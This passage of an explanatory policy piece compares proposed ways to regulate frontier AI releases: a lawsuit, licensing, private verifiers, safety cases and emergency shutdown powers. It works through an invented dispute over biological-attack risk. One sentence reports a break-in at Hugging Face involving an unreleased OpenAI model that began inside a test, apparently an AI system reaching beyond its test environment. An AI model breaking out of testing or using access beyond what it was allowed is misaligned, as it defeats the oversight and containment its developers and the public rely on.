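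The lawsuit would let a judge decide. A court can compel companies to hand over evidence and doesn't sell AI models. But it would be ruling on whether business conduct was unfair, and that legal question is poorly suited to deciding what chance of catastrophe is worth a medical advance. A ruling for the plaintiffs would also affect people around the world who had no part in the case. The plaintiffs can reply that the companies' decisions already affect people who had no part in them, and that a lawsuit gives the people at risk a hearing before a disaster, while Congress has yet to act.

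### Who would do what

The proposals leave several roles open. In the table, "probably" marks an inference from how courts and regulators normally work.

| Design | Sets the level | Estimates the risk | Verifies | Can stop a release | Can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard levels | Federal agencies | Agencies and company | Resident federal examiners | Not specified | Probably the company, in court |
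| Release licence | Regulator, such as the NSA | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, within a deadline | Probably the company, in court |
| Private verifiers | Government | Company and verifier | Licensed private body | Verifier or government | Probably the company, to the government |
| Safety case | Regulator | Company | Regulator and outside assessors | Regulator | Probably the company, in court |
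| Citizens' or mixed panel | Government, on the panel's advice | Experts who brief the panel | Left to another body | Left to another body | Left to another body |
| International agency | Member states | National regulators | International inspectors | National regulators | Probably member states |
| FRONTIER Act | Company, except in an emergency | Company | Licensed auditors | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Probably the company, in court |
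| California suit | Judge | Both sides' experts | Court | Court | Either side |

The right to appeal mostly goes to companies whose models a regulator has blocked. People who think a regulator has approved something too dangerous would usually have to bring their own court case, as Public Citizen is trying to do against the companies.

The power to stop a model also depends on details missing from the table. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, the Homeland Security Department could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside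 structured testing, while the break-in involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

### A disputed release

In an invented example, a company plans to release a model in a week. The company and an outside evaluator agree that without safeguards the model would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. The company thinks the safeguards would stop 98% of such attacks, but the evaluator, whose testers got past them more often, thinks they would stop 80%.

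*company: 0.5 points × 2% = 0.01 points, or 1 expected death a year*

*evaluator: 0.5 points × 20% = 0.1 points, or 10 expected deaths a year*

Suppose that the limit is 0.05 points. The model passes on the company's estimate and fails on the evaluator's.

Under a licensing law like the American AI Security Act, the NSA has already had the model for 23 days. It extends its review and runs its own tests. If it finds that the safeguards stop 85% of attacks, the added risk is 0.075 points, and it recommends better filters before release. But if its testers are busy and the 60 days run out, the company may release the model with the dispute unresolved, so a company that expects to lose the dispute can gain by answering the NSA's questions slowly.

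With private verifiers, the result depends on whom the company hired. If its licensed verifier reads both estimates and finds the company's more convincing, the model goes on sale next week. If the evaluator is the licensed verifier, the company has to improve its safeguards, and it may look for a more agreeable verifier next year. The government could reduce this temptation by assigning the company a verifier, or by requiring a second opinion whenever two estimates differ this much.

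A safety-case regulator would ask the company to explain the gap. The company might answer that the evaluator's testers were experts, whereas most attackers would be novices. The release waits until the company can show this, even though nobody has proved the evaluator right. If the company was right all along, customers will have waited for a model that was within the limit.

The two sides could settle much of the dispute with a joint test. They could recruit novices, agree on how much time and help each one gets, and count how many of 200 attempts get past the safeguards. The company's figure implies about 4 successes and the evaluator's about 40, so a result near either number would be fairly decisive. The company has the most reason to cooperate under the safety-case system, since unresolved doubt delays its release.
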